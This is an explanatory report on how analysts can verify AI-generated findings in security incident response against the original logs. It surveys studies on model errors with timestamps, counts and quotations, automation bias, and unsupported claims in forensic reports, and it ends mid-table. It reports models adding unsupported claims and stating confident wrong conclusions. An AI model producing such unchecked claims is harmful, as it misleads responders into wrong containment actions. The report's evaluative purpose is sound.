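# Checking AI-Generated Findings in Security Incident Response Against the Source Data

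## What AI does in incident response and what has to be checked

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security breach. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, regards it as a critical part of managing cyber risk and wants organisations to build it into all their operations. In larger organisations, it usually starts with a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches machines and networks for signs of attack.

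SOC analysts now give parts of this work to language models, which are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a chunk of text, often part of a word or number). The models return findings, which are statements about what happened that are meant to be acted on or recorded. A finding usually contains several claims. A claim is the smallest part that can be true or false by itself, such as one time or one count. An analyst checks a claim against the source records, which are the original log lines, packet records or file entries it is based on. If those records contain no evidence for the claim, it is unsupported, even if it happens to be true.

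### Logs, beacons and one connection record

A log is a file where a program records each event of a certain kind, such as a login, a delivered email or a network connection. Each machine keeps its own logs, often in its own format. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many machines and lets analysts search them with a query language.

Analysts often search network logs for signs of command and control (C2), the channel through which an attacker directs a compromised machine. Firewalls tend to block incoming connections, so malware commonly connects outwards to fetch instructions. Repeated outbound connections at roughly regular intervals are called beaconing. The interval is the time between the starts of two consecutive connections from one source to one destination. Attackers often add random variation to it, called jitter, to make the pattern harder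 to spot. Plenty of harmless software, such as update checkers and monitoring tools, also connects on a timer.

All of this leaves traces in connection records. The table breaks down a real record from the manual page on *conn.log*, the connection log of the network monitor Zeek. It leaves out some packet counts and flags.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ts | 1591367999.430166 | Start time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970: 14:39:59 UTC on 5 June 2020 |
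| uid | C5bLoe2Mvxqhawzqqd | Identifier that links the connection to entries in Zeek's other logs |
| id.orig_h, id.orig_p | 192.168.4.76, 46378 | Address and port of the machine that opened the connection |
| id.resp_h, id.resp_p | 31.3.245.133, 80 | Address and port of the machine that answered |
| proto, service | tcp, http | Transport protocol and application: an ordinary web request |
| duration | 0.254 (rounded) | Length of the connection in seconds |
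| orig_bytes, resp_bytes | 77, 295 | Bytes of content from the opening and the answering side |
| conn_state | SF | Normal opening and normal close |

Zeek takes a connection's start time from its first packet, so subtracting one start time from the next gives the interval between two connections. An analyst who doubts a value can check it against the captured packets. For the 77 bytes, the manual shows a decoded packet containing a short web request, and counting the request's bytes gives 77. The records also have small faults. According to Zeek's field reference, byte counts for TCP connections can be inaccurate because Zeek calculates them from sequence numbers, and the duration leaves out some trailing packets.

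The site name, testmyids.com, appears only in the packet, not in the record. Neither one includes the connection's purpose, so an analyst who calls the connection hostile or harmless is relying on other information.

### From alert to report

An investigation usually begins with an alert, an automatic warning that some activity matches a rule. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) asked 444 practitioners what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from security software on individual machines came first (86%), then automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%). In the same survey, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one.

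The analyst's first task is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is genuine and how urgent it is. Language models have begun to do some of this work. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. One of them, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, already had a model handling "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag logins to one account from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Most of the others wanted a model to assist with triage, not run it.

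A model's performance at triage seems to depend heavily on the evidence it can access. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an experiment from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Four models received an alert and a summary of network logs, and none identified any malicious cases. When the researchers let the same models choose queries to run against the logs, they identified an average of 93% of malicious cases. The increase from zero is fairly good evidence that access to the logs helps, but the 93% is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere, because the experiment covered one attack scenario and the model that caught every malicious case also marked every harmless one as uncertain.

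If the alert looks genuine, the analyst searches the logs for related activity. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 56% of respondents' teams used generative AI to analyse logs. Often the model translates a plain-language question into the SIEM's query language. The security chief with the impossible-traveller system liked this because it required no technical knowledge, but other interviewees told Thurner and colleagues that general-purpose models frequently wrote incorrect queries. A query with the wrong field or time range may still return genuine rows, but for a different question from the one the analyst asked, and a person who cannot read the query has no way of noticing. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

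An analysis agent is a language model that runs queries and programs over evidence in several steps and reports the result. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built one with a fairly typical design to test eleven models. The model writes down what to examine next and issues a command, for example to a program that decodes captured traffic. A summarising step then reduces the output to key points, which the model uses to plan its next command. When the output is too long (the paper gives 64,000 tokens as an example limit), the agent cuts it into segments and summarises each one together with the summary so far. The final answer may therefore rest on a summary of summaries, and if one step drops or alters a figure, the error remains unless the agent returns to the original file. The best model answered every question correctly in 8 of 25 investigations.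 That score is probably out of date, even if the design is still current, because newer models have overtaken the strongest ones tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The next step is to build a timeline of what the attacker did and when. The events are usually scattered over several logs. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, show how a model can connect them. Their system first runs fixed queries that reduce the logs to tallies, then gives a model the relevant tallies and asks which machines the attacker compromised, what happened in what order, or what to do about it. In one case with 3,694 log events, the intrusion alerts pointed to the address 10.1.17.215 but not to a person. Login records tied that address to a user account and a computer, and web records showed it fetching a script from an outside server. The model connected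 the three kinds of record through the shared address and named the user, the computer and the script.

Cadet and colleagues also tried the same case without the fixed queries, giving each model as many raw events as it could take in at once, between 22 and 158 of the 3,694. These events all came from the start of the log and were mostly harmless. Every model identified the victim's machine but missed the attacker's servers, which appeared only in later events. The OpenAI models tested also gave the computer's name as the user's name, with or without the queries.

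The last step is the report to managers, customers or the authorities. Analysts find writing it tedious, and 40% of respondents in Bromiley's survey used generative AI for it. One engineer, whose team was testing AI-written reports, told Thurner and colleagues that the quality might not satisfy customers, but later wrote to say the system was in production. *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on automated incident reports, cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors, while summaries with a person involved were more reliable.

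In Bromiley's survey of 536 practitioners, run by the SANS Institute (2026), about two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Respondents could report only the errors they had noticed. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance on model output as the greatest of five risks, and a few admitted that they did not always verify the output.

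### Six kinds of claim

An AI report mixes very different kinds of claims, often in a single sentence. The examples below come from the Zeek record, except for the count and the last two examples, which are made up.

| What the claim is about | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a record | Zeek logged a connection from 192.168.4.76 to 31.3.245.133 | A search for the record |
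| Content of a record | The opening machine sent 77 bytes | Reading the field |
| Number of records | The machine made 12 such connections that day | A recount under a stated rule |
| Time | The connection began at 14:39:59 UTC | Arithmetic on timestamps, plus knowledge of the clocks |
| Pattern | The connections recur at regular intervals | A calculation, plus a decision about what counts as regular |
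| Meaning | An attacker controls the machine | Judgement |

Claims about whether records exist, what they contain and how many there are need a deterministic check, which is a fixed query or program that gives the same answer every time on the same data. Asking a language model again does not count, because the model may repeat its mistake or make a new one.

The analyst has to know what the check covers. If a search finds no record of a reported event, the model may have invented the event, or the record may never have reached the SIEM. Hubbard (2026), in *The Augmented Analyst*, calls silent failures in log collection one of the most dangerous problems in the field, such as when a firewall stops logging and nobody finds out until they try to reconstruct an attack. To check a count, the analyst also needs a rule for what to count, because one event can leave several log lines.

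A program can partly check findings about times and patterns. It can subtract two timestamps exactly, but the result is reliable only if both clocks were right and both logs used the same time zone. It can also list every interval between a machine's connections to a server, but a person still has to decide how much the intervals can vary and still count as "regular".

Claims about what events mean depend on knowledge that may not be in any log. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft. It described the transfers correctly, but they were the company's scheduled backups. Cadet and colleagues saw a similar failure when GPT-5.2, asked to identify command-and-control servers, listed addresses that belonged to Microsoft's cloud. Recomputing the figures would not have exposed either mistake, but it is still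 worth doing because a judgement based on a wrong interval or a non-existent log line is unsupported, however sensible it sounds.

### An invented incident

The following AI summary and the machines and events in it are invented. The address 203.0.113.50 comes from a block that internet standards reserve for examples.

> Host 10.0.4.17 contacted 203.0.113.50 every 78 seconds. The phishing mail arrived about five hours before the first connection. A server log contains the entry "Failed password for admin from 203.0.113.50". Forty logins failed.

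All four statements will turn out to be wrong or misleading when checked against the source records. They are, in order, claims about a pattern, a time, the content of a record and a number. The summary contains no claim about meaning, but most responders would infer within seconds that an email delivered malware, that the malware is beaconing, and that the attacker's server is also guessing passwords.

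"Every 78 seconds" suggests a beacon. A responder might cut 10.0.4.17 off from the network, block the outside address, and search the SIEM for other machines making outbound connections at the same interval. If the host is an important server or the address belongs to a business partner, containment does damage, which is what the SOC manager with the backup problem feared from a wrong answer. A search for 78-second intervals could also miss all the other infected machines, and the responder might take the empty result as reassurance.

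Responders use the five-hour gap to decide where to look. They might search the host's activity during those hours for whatever the mail triggered, or they might conclude from so long a gap that the attacker got in another way and stop treating the mail as the cause. If the gap is wrong, they will search the wrong hours and may also misidentify how the attacker got in.

The quoted log line is likely to be the most persuasive of the four, because readers take quotation marks as a sign of exact words. It links the outside address to an attempt on a named account. A responder who trusts it might lock the admin account and record a single attacker behind both the connections and the logins. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much harm a mistaken lock does. One analyst thought it a minor problem, since an administrator can unlock the account the next day, while another considered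 automated actions like this too risky. A mistaken lock would do more harm if the responders needed that account to get into the server.

Forty failed logins look like small-scale password guessing. A responder might use the number to rate the severity of the incident and repeat it in the report to customers. They might also write a SIEM rule that alerts at 30 failures, and that rule would stay in force after the incident closed.

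## Why wrong numbers, times and quotations look right

"Every 78 seconds", the five-hour gap, the quoted log line and the forty failed logins in the invented summary would all read the same if they were true, so a responder cannot find the errors just by reading the summary more carefully. The errors look right partly because of how language models produce figures and quotations, and partly because of how people read them.

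### Numbers and timestamps as tokens

A language model receives a timestamp as pieces of text called tokens, which a program called a tokeniser produces, rather than as a quantity. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokeniser cuts a run of digits into groups of three from the left and puts any one or two remaining digits in a last group. The start time in the Zeek record, 1591367999, therefore becomes 159, 136, 799 and 9. A connection 78 seconds later would start at 1591368077, which becomes 159, 136, 807 and 7. Unless the model uses a program to subtract one number from the other, it has to work out the difference from these groups, whose boundaries don't correspond to minutes or seconds.

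Tokenisers cut up dates in much the same way. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) give the example of "20250312", which can become "202", "503" and "12". The middle token then holds the last digit of the year and the whole month. They gave models 400 date calculations, such as finding the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, each in five formats. GPT-4o-mini answered 57% correctly and OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, 65%. Heavier splitting was associated with accuracy losses of up to ten percentage points on unusual dates. Yet nearly all the models correctly judged about nine times in ten whether two differently formatted dates were the same, so they could evidently read dates better than calculate with them.

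A follow-up by partly the same team, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the way dates are split into tokens is not the main problem in English. It tested 20 models on date arithmetic, time-zone conversion and the order of events in five languages. In languages with plenty of training text, splitting dates into digits often did little harm, and accuracy depended more on how neatly a model's internal representation put the years in order. GPT-4o got only 54% of the English questions right. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both papers, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance.

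### Calculating and counting without a program

Long addition runs from right to left because each column may pass a carry to the next. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it must write the first digits before it reaches the columns that might change them. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps first, but it also produces those steps by predicting tokens.

Bie and colleagues at Google asked several leading models to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. One common error was to carry a one when a column added up to only 9, so that 10 + 19 might come out as 39. Another was to misalign the two numbers. Together, these accounted for 88% of Claude Opus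 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The error rates probably overstate the risk for a simple subtraction, because a timestamp in seconds has only ten digits and newer models have appeared since. The form of the errors is more useful to know. A wrong carry changes one digit by one and leaves the rest of the number looking reasonable. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found a similar pattern when they gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits at the lower end of the answer mostly matched the correct digits in being odd or even, while wrong digits at the upper end tended to be off by one. A reader who only checks whether a result is about the right size would accept many of these answers.

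Counting causes different problems. A program that counts log lines adds one to a variable for every match. A model has no such variable unless it writes down a running total, and even that may not help. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. The typical model gave exact answers up to about 50 items, and the best reached 627. Beyond its limit, each model's accuracy collapsed within a narrow range. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers or missed the true count by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors. Switching reasoning on made no difference to the median model. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical, because a model can note that it has reached 40 but cannot tie the note to a particular item.

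Log lines usually have different timestamps, which a model can use to identify them in its notes. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) is therefore a closer comparison. It tested models with and without reasoning on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens that contained up to 20 hidden target items. Reasoning helped considerably, but accuracy still fell when there were many items in a long passage. The paper treats each item as a separate chance of failure. On that assumption, a model with a 2% chance of going wrong on each failed login has only about a 45% chance of counting 40 of them exactly.

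Models count short lists much more reliably. In *The Position Curse* (2026), all but the smallest Qwen3.5 model counted lists of up to 20 items with at least 96% accuracy. But a model that counts one list correctly may miscount another. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that accuracy changed with the kind of thing the model was counting, even when the task stayed the same.

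A model can also give a wrong count even when its internal state contains the right one. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), researchers trained a simple readout on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-32B. The readout gave the correct list length at least 75% of the time at every length tested, while the model's own answers were right 0 to 25% of the time at some odd lengths.

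### Quotations rebuilt token by token

A model that quotes a log line generates it again one token at a time, whereas copying and pasting keeps the characters unchanged. Having the original in the model's input makes the right next token very likely but not certain. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) names paraphrase and this token-by-token regeneration as sources of error, and proposes a method that outputs verified copies of the source text instead.

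*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and on lists of 200 to 500 entries. Every model became less accurate as the input grew, and the models did especially badly on strings with many repeated parts. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) compared random letters with repetitive strings of up to 3,000 characters. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 112 trials, all with repetitive strings.

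Repetition probably matters because a model has to keep its place in the source while it copies. If the words it has just written occur in several places, it may continue from the wrong one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes more broadly that models make errors when a task requires precise attention among many similar tokens.

Hundreds of lines in a server log may start with "Failed password for" and differ only in the account, the address and the time. A model could begin copying one of these lines and finish with the address from another, and every part of the resulting quotation would be genuine. None of these experiments used server logs, and most of their strings were far longer than a log line, so they cannot show how often this happens. A current model probably copies most single lines correctly.

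Copying errors matter even when nobody sees them, because models also copy data into tool calls, the text they send to other programs. An agent that miscopies an address into a query will search for the wrong machine. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence into a tool call. Both were exact up to a few hundred items and then corrupted the sequence.

### Familiar values and missing records

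Each token a model writes depends on its training as well as the text before it. Sixty seconds is a familiar beacon interval, so if the log shows irregular intervals of around a minute, "60" may be the most likely word after "every", even if no interval lasted 60 seconds. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from counting experiments, not beacons. Besides the round numbers that Dai and Fan found, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports that one Gemma model's most frequent wrong answers were 10, 12 and 11. A familiar wrong value is also harder to catch because the analyst half expects it.

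Other errors start before the model writes anything. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. If each connection record took up 100 tokens, a window of a million tokens would hold 10,000 records, and many networks produce far more than that in a day. The software around the model then has to leave something out. It may cut off the rest of the file, as in Cadet and colleagues' test without fixed queries. It may replace records with summaries, as Jajodia and colleagues' agent does. In a long chat, it may drop the oldest material. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, points out that this can include the user's original instructions.

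In each case, the model describes what is left of the log and can use the same words it would use for the complete log. Help Net Security reports that the attack that went unnoticed in the Oslo experiment had left traces in the logs on which the summary was based.

A model can miscount even when the whole input fits in its context window. In Dai and Fan's tests, the median model began miscounting after using 0.045% of its advertised window.

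### When an agent runs code

Current analysis agents usually run queries and programs instead of doing arithmetic themselves. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on a log-review task in which the models used ordinary Unix command-line tools. Running code improves calculation. In the addition experiment by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could write short programs, but it still made errors when it did not use the tool or copied the program's answer incorrectly.

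However, a program only calculates what the agent tells it to. The agent chooses which records to include, which field to read, what period to cover and what unit the numbers are in. The examples below are invented, but the first two use fields from the Zeek record.

| Wrong choice | What the agent does | What the report gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Counts only connections that opened and closed normally (SF) | It leaves out attempts that the outside server never answered |
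| Field | Reads resp_bytes when asked how much the machine sent | It gives 295 bytes, when the machine sent 77 |
| Time window | Searches 5 June in UTC for an office in New York | It leaves out the last four hours of the office's day |
| Unit | Reads a firewall's 254 milliseconds as seconds | It describes a quarter-second connection as lasting over four minutes |

The arithmetic is correct in all four cases, and rerunning the code would give the same wrong answer. A deterministic check therefore has to start from the question the analyst wanted to ask, not from the agent's query.

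This kind of error may be harder to suspect than a slip in mental arithmetic. An analyst who sees that the agent ran a program has good reason to trust the sum, and can easily extend that trust to the choice of records.

### What a reader can and cannot notice

People catch many errors in writing because something sounds wrong. A wrong digit in an address breaks no rule of grammar or spelling, so readers and spellcheckers can easily miss it. Extra digits can even make a figure more convincing. "Every 77.9 seconds" suggests that somebody measured the interval carefully, but a program can print any number of decimal places, however poor the data.

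Omissions are even harder to notice, because a timeline with four events looks complete whether the log contained four relevant events or nine. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, fully automatic incident summaries left out important details in 35% of cases.

Even experienced reviewers can miss these problems when a report is well written. In 2026, Cisco Talos published a trial of AI-written reports. Its incident responders had found that models given raw notes produced reports that looked polished but often contained significant inaccuracies. They tried to control this with separate prompts for different parts of the report, fixed templates and strict limits on the sources the model could use.

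The report they tested described a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through how they would handle an invented attack, rather than a real incident. The team chose it partly because the author could check it at a glance against the notes. A forensic report contains timestamps and file paths that are difficult to verify by hand, so the trial avoided the kinds of claims that cause the most trouble in an incident report.

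A peer, a professional editor and a manager then reviewed the sample report without knowing that a model had written it. All three praised it, and the peer said it had far fewer typos and grammatical errors than the average report. Talos concluded that writing quality had not noticeably dropped, and predicted that the method would halve drafting time, even after counting the manual editing and the 10% of the text that people still had to write.

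The post describes this as a test of writing quality and does not mention the reviewers receiving the exercise notes or comparing any statement with them. Their praise, though for a single report, is decent evidence that AI text can pass an ordinary editorial review, but it is hardly evidence that the report was accurate.

The team also reports problems in the same post. When they edited several reports in one session, material from one report turned up in another, even after they had deleted the first report's notes from the project. A prompt for proofreading finished reports found misspellings well, but it invented grammar problems and missed real ones, with a success rate below 50%. It also caught an issue in some runs on the same draft and missed it in others. Asking a model to proofread a report for wrong timestamps seems unwise if it is this unreliable at finding grammar errors, which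 are visible on the page.

### Analysts who were told "safe"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) opens with the claim that security analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without it. The figures match a randomised trial at Microsoft, which is almost certainly the original source.

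In that trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent. A control group of 52 worked without them. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, with the likely malicious ones first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

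The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. For each false "safe" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached an explanation that suited a harmless one. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Every analyst's queue contained one malicious email of this kind. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the email 46% of the time (roughly 26 people), compared with 17% (roughly 9 people) in the control group.

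The threefold increase in missed attacks applies only to attacks that the AI had wrongly called safe, a condition that the popular version of the claim leaves out. When the agent correctly called an email malicious, 88% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, and 82% of the control group reached the same answer on their own, a difference that could easily be chance. Analysts who saw a false "malicious" verdict were also not significantly more likely than the control group to call the email malicious. Bono estimates that the agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly by reducing the number of emails they had to look at.

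The effect is still surprisingly large, given that the participants were professionals, their pay depended partly on accuracy, and the instructions stated that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. Some of the gap may come from the order of the emails, which was random for the control group, while the group with verdicts saw the falsely cleared email somewhere after the first five. Results from the third group could have helped separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper's table of missed emails covers only the other two groups.

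Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent marks as safe, and that the agent should close them automatically. That would save time, but analysts caught 54% of the emails the agent had wrongly marked as safe, and automatic closure would have missed these. The better policy depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage one missed email can do.

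Research outside security has had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, which makes Bono's result somewhat unusual. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimate from a tissue image before they saw the AI's. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate is not directly comparable with Bono's 46%, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Still, making their own estimate first may have protected the experts.

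The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. In incident response, checking almost always takes extra work, because the analyst has to open the SIEM, write a query and read the results.

A "safe" verdict is especially hard to check because it rests on what the agent did not find, and Antipov warns that a missing log does not prove safety.

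### Stated confidence

It would help if a model were reliably less confident in its wrong claims. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. To test calibration in incident response, someone would have to check many such claims against the source records.

The evidence from security teams is much weaker. In Bromiley's survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) lists confident output that turned out to be wrong among the main complaints. Confident errors therefore happen often enough for people to remember them, but the survey did not test whether confident claims are wrong less often than hesitant ones.

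There is reason to be cautious about a model's stated confidence for now, because the model produces the words "high confidence" in the same way as the figure they describe, by predicting tokens. The counting experiments also showed that a model's answer can be wrong even when its internal state holds the correct number. The 95% accuracy figure that Bono gave his analysts, by contrast, measured how often the agent's "not malicious" verdicts had been right on a large sample. But the analysts could not use it to identify which of the 20 emails marked safe was the malicious one.

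## What studies find when AI findings are compared with the evidence

The best evidence on how often models make wrong claims comes from studies that compare model output with the source records, because neither careful reading nor a model's stated confidence reliably exposes errors. Several papers from 2026 made this comparison. The error rates they report range from about 5% to 68%, largely because the studies defined errors differently and tested models of very different strength. None tested whether a model reports a beacon's interval correctly.

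### Unsupported claims in forensic reports

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, checked AI reports one claim at a time. In July 2026 they gave three models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-235B) evidence from two Android phones and asked each model for one report per phone. The models had no tools and were told to use only the supplied evidence, cite it and say where it was insufficient.

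The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and compared each one with the evidence. They called a claim supported if the evidence backed its content, contradicted if it contained an incompatible value, and unsupported if it did neither. They found that 424 claims were supported, 163 were unsupported and 4 were contradicted. Another 4 were overstated or incomplete, and 17 had no factual content to check. Unsupported and contradicted claims made up 28% of the 595 factual ones.

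The models often added claims that the records did not establish. These unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones by about 40 to 1, so an analyst who only looked for contradictions would have missed nearly all the errors. Das and colleagues point out that a file, a timestamp or an identifier does not by itself show who used a phone or what they intended.

The second phone, an old LG, tested whether the models would report findings when there were none to report. The models received 65 records from it, and the researchers had decided beforehand that none justified a reportable finding, so a correct report would have said so. Instead, the three models produced 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported, 1 was contradicted, 1 was overstated and 8 were supported. The other 17, all from Llama, had no factual content. Das and colleagues call this a stress test and warn against treating it as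 typical. Still, an analyst who asks a model to write up a false alarm puts it in a similar position, because the request for a report implies that something happened.

On the first phone, all three models included all 27 facts the researchers expected in a report. Yet 13% of Qwen's claims and 39% of Llama's were unsupported, and Llama gave no valid citations. A reviewer who checked only for those 27 facts would have passed all three reports.

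The 28% figure is rough. Each model wrote only one report per phone, and three of the paper's authors labelled the claims. Their first and second assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, so about a fifth of the labels needed a further decision. Two of the three models were small, and none could run queries. Stronger models with tools might well do better, but the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

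*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* reported inaccuracies in 42% of fully automatic incident summaries and omissions in 35%. Neither figure is a good estimate for a report written today, because the paper appeared in 2025 and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Teams have also changed how they produce reports, but neither the Cisco Talos trial nor Thurner and colleagues' interviews provided a count of factual errors. Das and colleagues offer a newer measurement, though for phones rather than security incidents.

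### Values copied and values connected

Error rates are much lower when a model only has to pull values out of records. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026), GPT-4 extracted names, email addresses, timestamps and search terms from 2,000 database rows. The rows came from a phone image made for a forensics competition, so the researchers could compare the output with published solutions. Of the 42 items GPT-4 returned, 40 were correct.

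The paper reports this 95% under three names (accuracy, precision and integrity), but it is one result, based on only 42 items. If those items were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 16%. The paper also reports that GPT-4 found 100% of the relevant evidence, but the researchers calculated this by assuming that the model had missed nothing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, even though the paper came out in February 2026.

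The connections between values are more informative. The researchers built a graph that linked items to each other, such as a timestamp to the app that recorded it, and found 68 of the 72 links correct. All four incorrect links connected a value to an app, and the values were two timestamps and two email addresses. One linked the time 02:29:19 on 25 June 2021 to Twitter, although the record did not contain enough information to identify the app. The paper's list of correct links includes one that describes the same moment as Twitter activity, so the scoring was not fully consistent. In an incident timeline, the equivalent mistake would be a correct time next to the wrong program or machine. An analyst who searched the log for the timestamp alone would find it, and the claim would seem to be confirmed.

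Models can also fail to copy values correctly. SANS Technology Institute's *Research Review Journal* (2026) summarises a test by Nicholas Peterson, who asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o to convert 200 indicators of compromise into a standard format. These indicators are details, such as addresses, that analysts search for when looking for an attacker. Every output had the correct form, but both models often omitted or altered hashes, the long strings of letters and digits that identify a file by its content. Both models are now old, but the result is still useful because software that checks only the format would have accepted every output.

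### Missed attacks and false alarms

The two phone studies began with evidence that somebody had already selected. In an incident, a model also has to find the relevant events, and it can fail by missing an attack or by reporting one that did not happen. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. Their test set, AuditBench, contains 51 scenarios built from operating-system logs, which record what each program on a machine reads, writes and runs. The team produced 25 in a laboratory and took 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA.

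The models had four tasks: deciding whether an alert was genuine, and finding signs of persistence (ways for an attacker to keep access), lateral movement (connections that let an attacker control another machine) and exfiltration (theft of data). The five models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They could not search the logs. Instead, software split each log into segments, usually of 400 lines, asked the model the same question about each one and combined the answers.

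When judging alerts in the OpTC logs, all five models detected all five attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked 116 of 145 harmless segments as malicious, while GPT-5 marked 12. An attack counted as detected if a model flagged any segment of that log, even a harmless one, so a model that flagged every segment would also have received a perfect detection score.

Lateral movement was the hardest task on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most cases in the OpTC logs, 7 of 19, but it also reported 30 false ones, so fewer than one in five of its reports were right. The paper's false-positive rate of 0.05% is correct, but it divides the 30 errors by all 61,121 log lines. The number of wrong reports among the 37 matters far more to an analyst who has to follow them up.

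Different models usually made different mistakes. Across the four tasks, 350 false alarms in the compact log format came from only one or two models each, and 19 came from four or five. Anand and colleagues suggest that combining several models might reduce false alarms. It probably would, but several models can still make the same mistake, as they did in those 19 cases, so agreement between them can't replace a check against other evidence.

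The team found that in 18 of these 19 errors, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One harmless scheduled task was called "clear_logs", and Gemini 2.5 Pro called its execution "the most damning evidence" of an attack. A search of the log would have confirmed that the task existed and ran, but the model was wrong to treat this as evidence of an attack. Four of the 19 involved activity that even people could disagree about, such as a change that disabled system integrity checks. These counted as errors only because the dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless.

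Anand and colleagues also scored the explanations that models gave for attacks they had correctly identified. Average scores for the four tasks ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5. These scores may be unreliable because the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under test, and two researchers who rated 30 of the explanations by hand agreed with each other only moderately. The scores also leave out explanations for false alarms, which are the most likely to mislead an analyst.

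### What happens when models can query the logs

An analyst normally runs a search, reads the result and decides what to search for next. In *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS paper on AI agents in forensic triage, Blackard (2026) similarly writes that an investigation usually needs more than a static summary, and describes the usefulness of language models for this work as still uncertain. ExCyTIn-Bench, which Anand and colleagues contrast with their own test set, is built around searching. It gives a model query access to a database of logs from Microsoft services and asks detailed questions about an incident.

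In the Oslo experiment that Help Net Security described, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov compared the same models with and without queries (*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, 2026). They used half an hour of logs from a web server under attack and half an hour from the same server at a quiet time. They invented an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour" and had four inexpensive models judge each set of logs 100 times.

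In the basic version, the model received the alert and a summary with event counts, the most frequent warnings and the most active addresses. In the full version, it could choose up to four ready-made queries, write one of its own and search the text logs for keywords. A second call to the model condensed the results, and a third gave a verdict based only on the condensed results. The table shows how often each model gave the correct verdict.

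| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, with queries | Harmless, summary only | Harmless, with queries |
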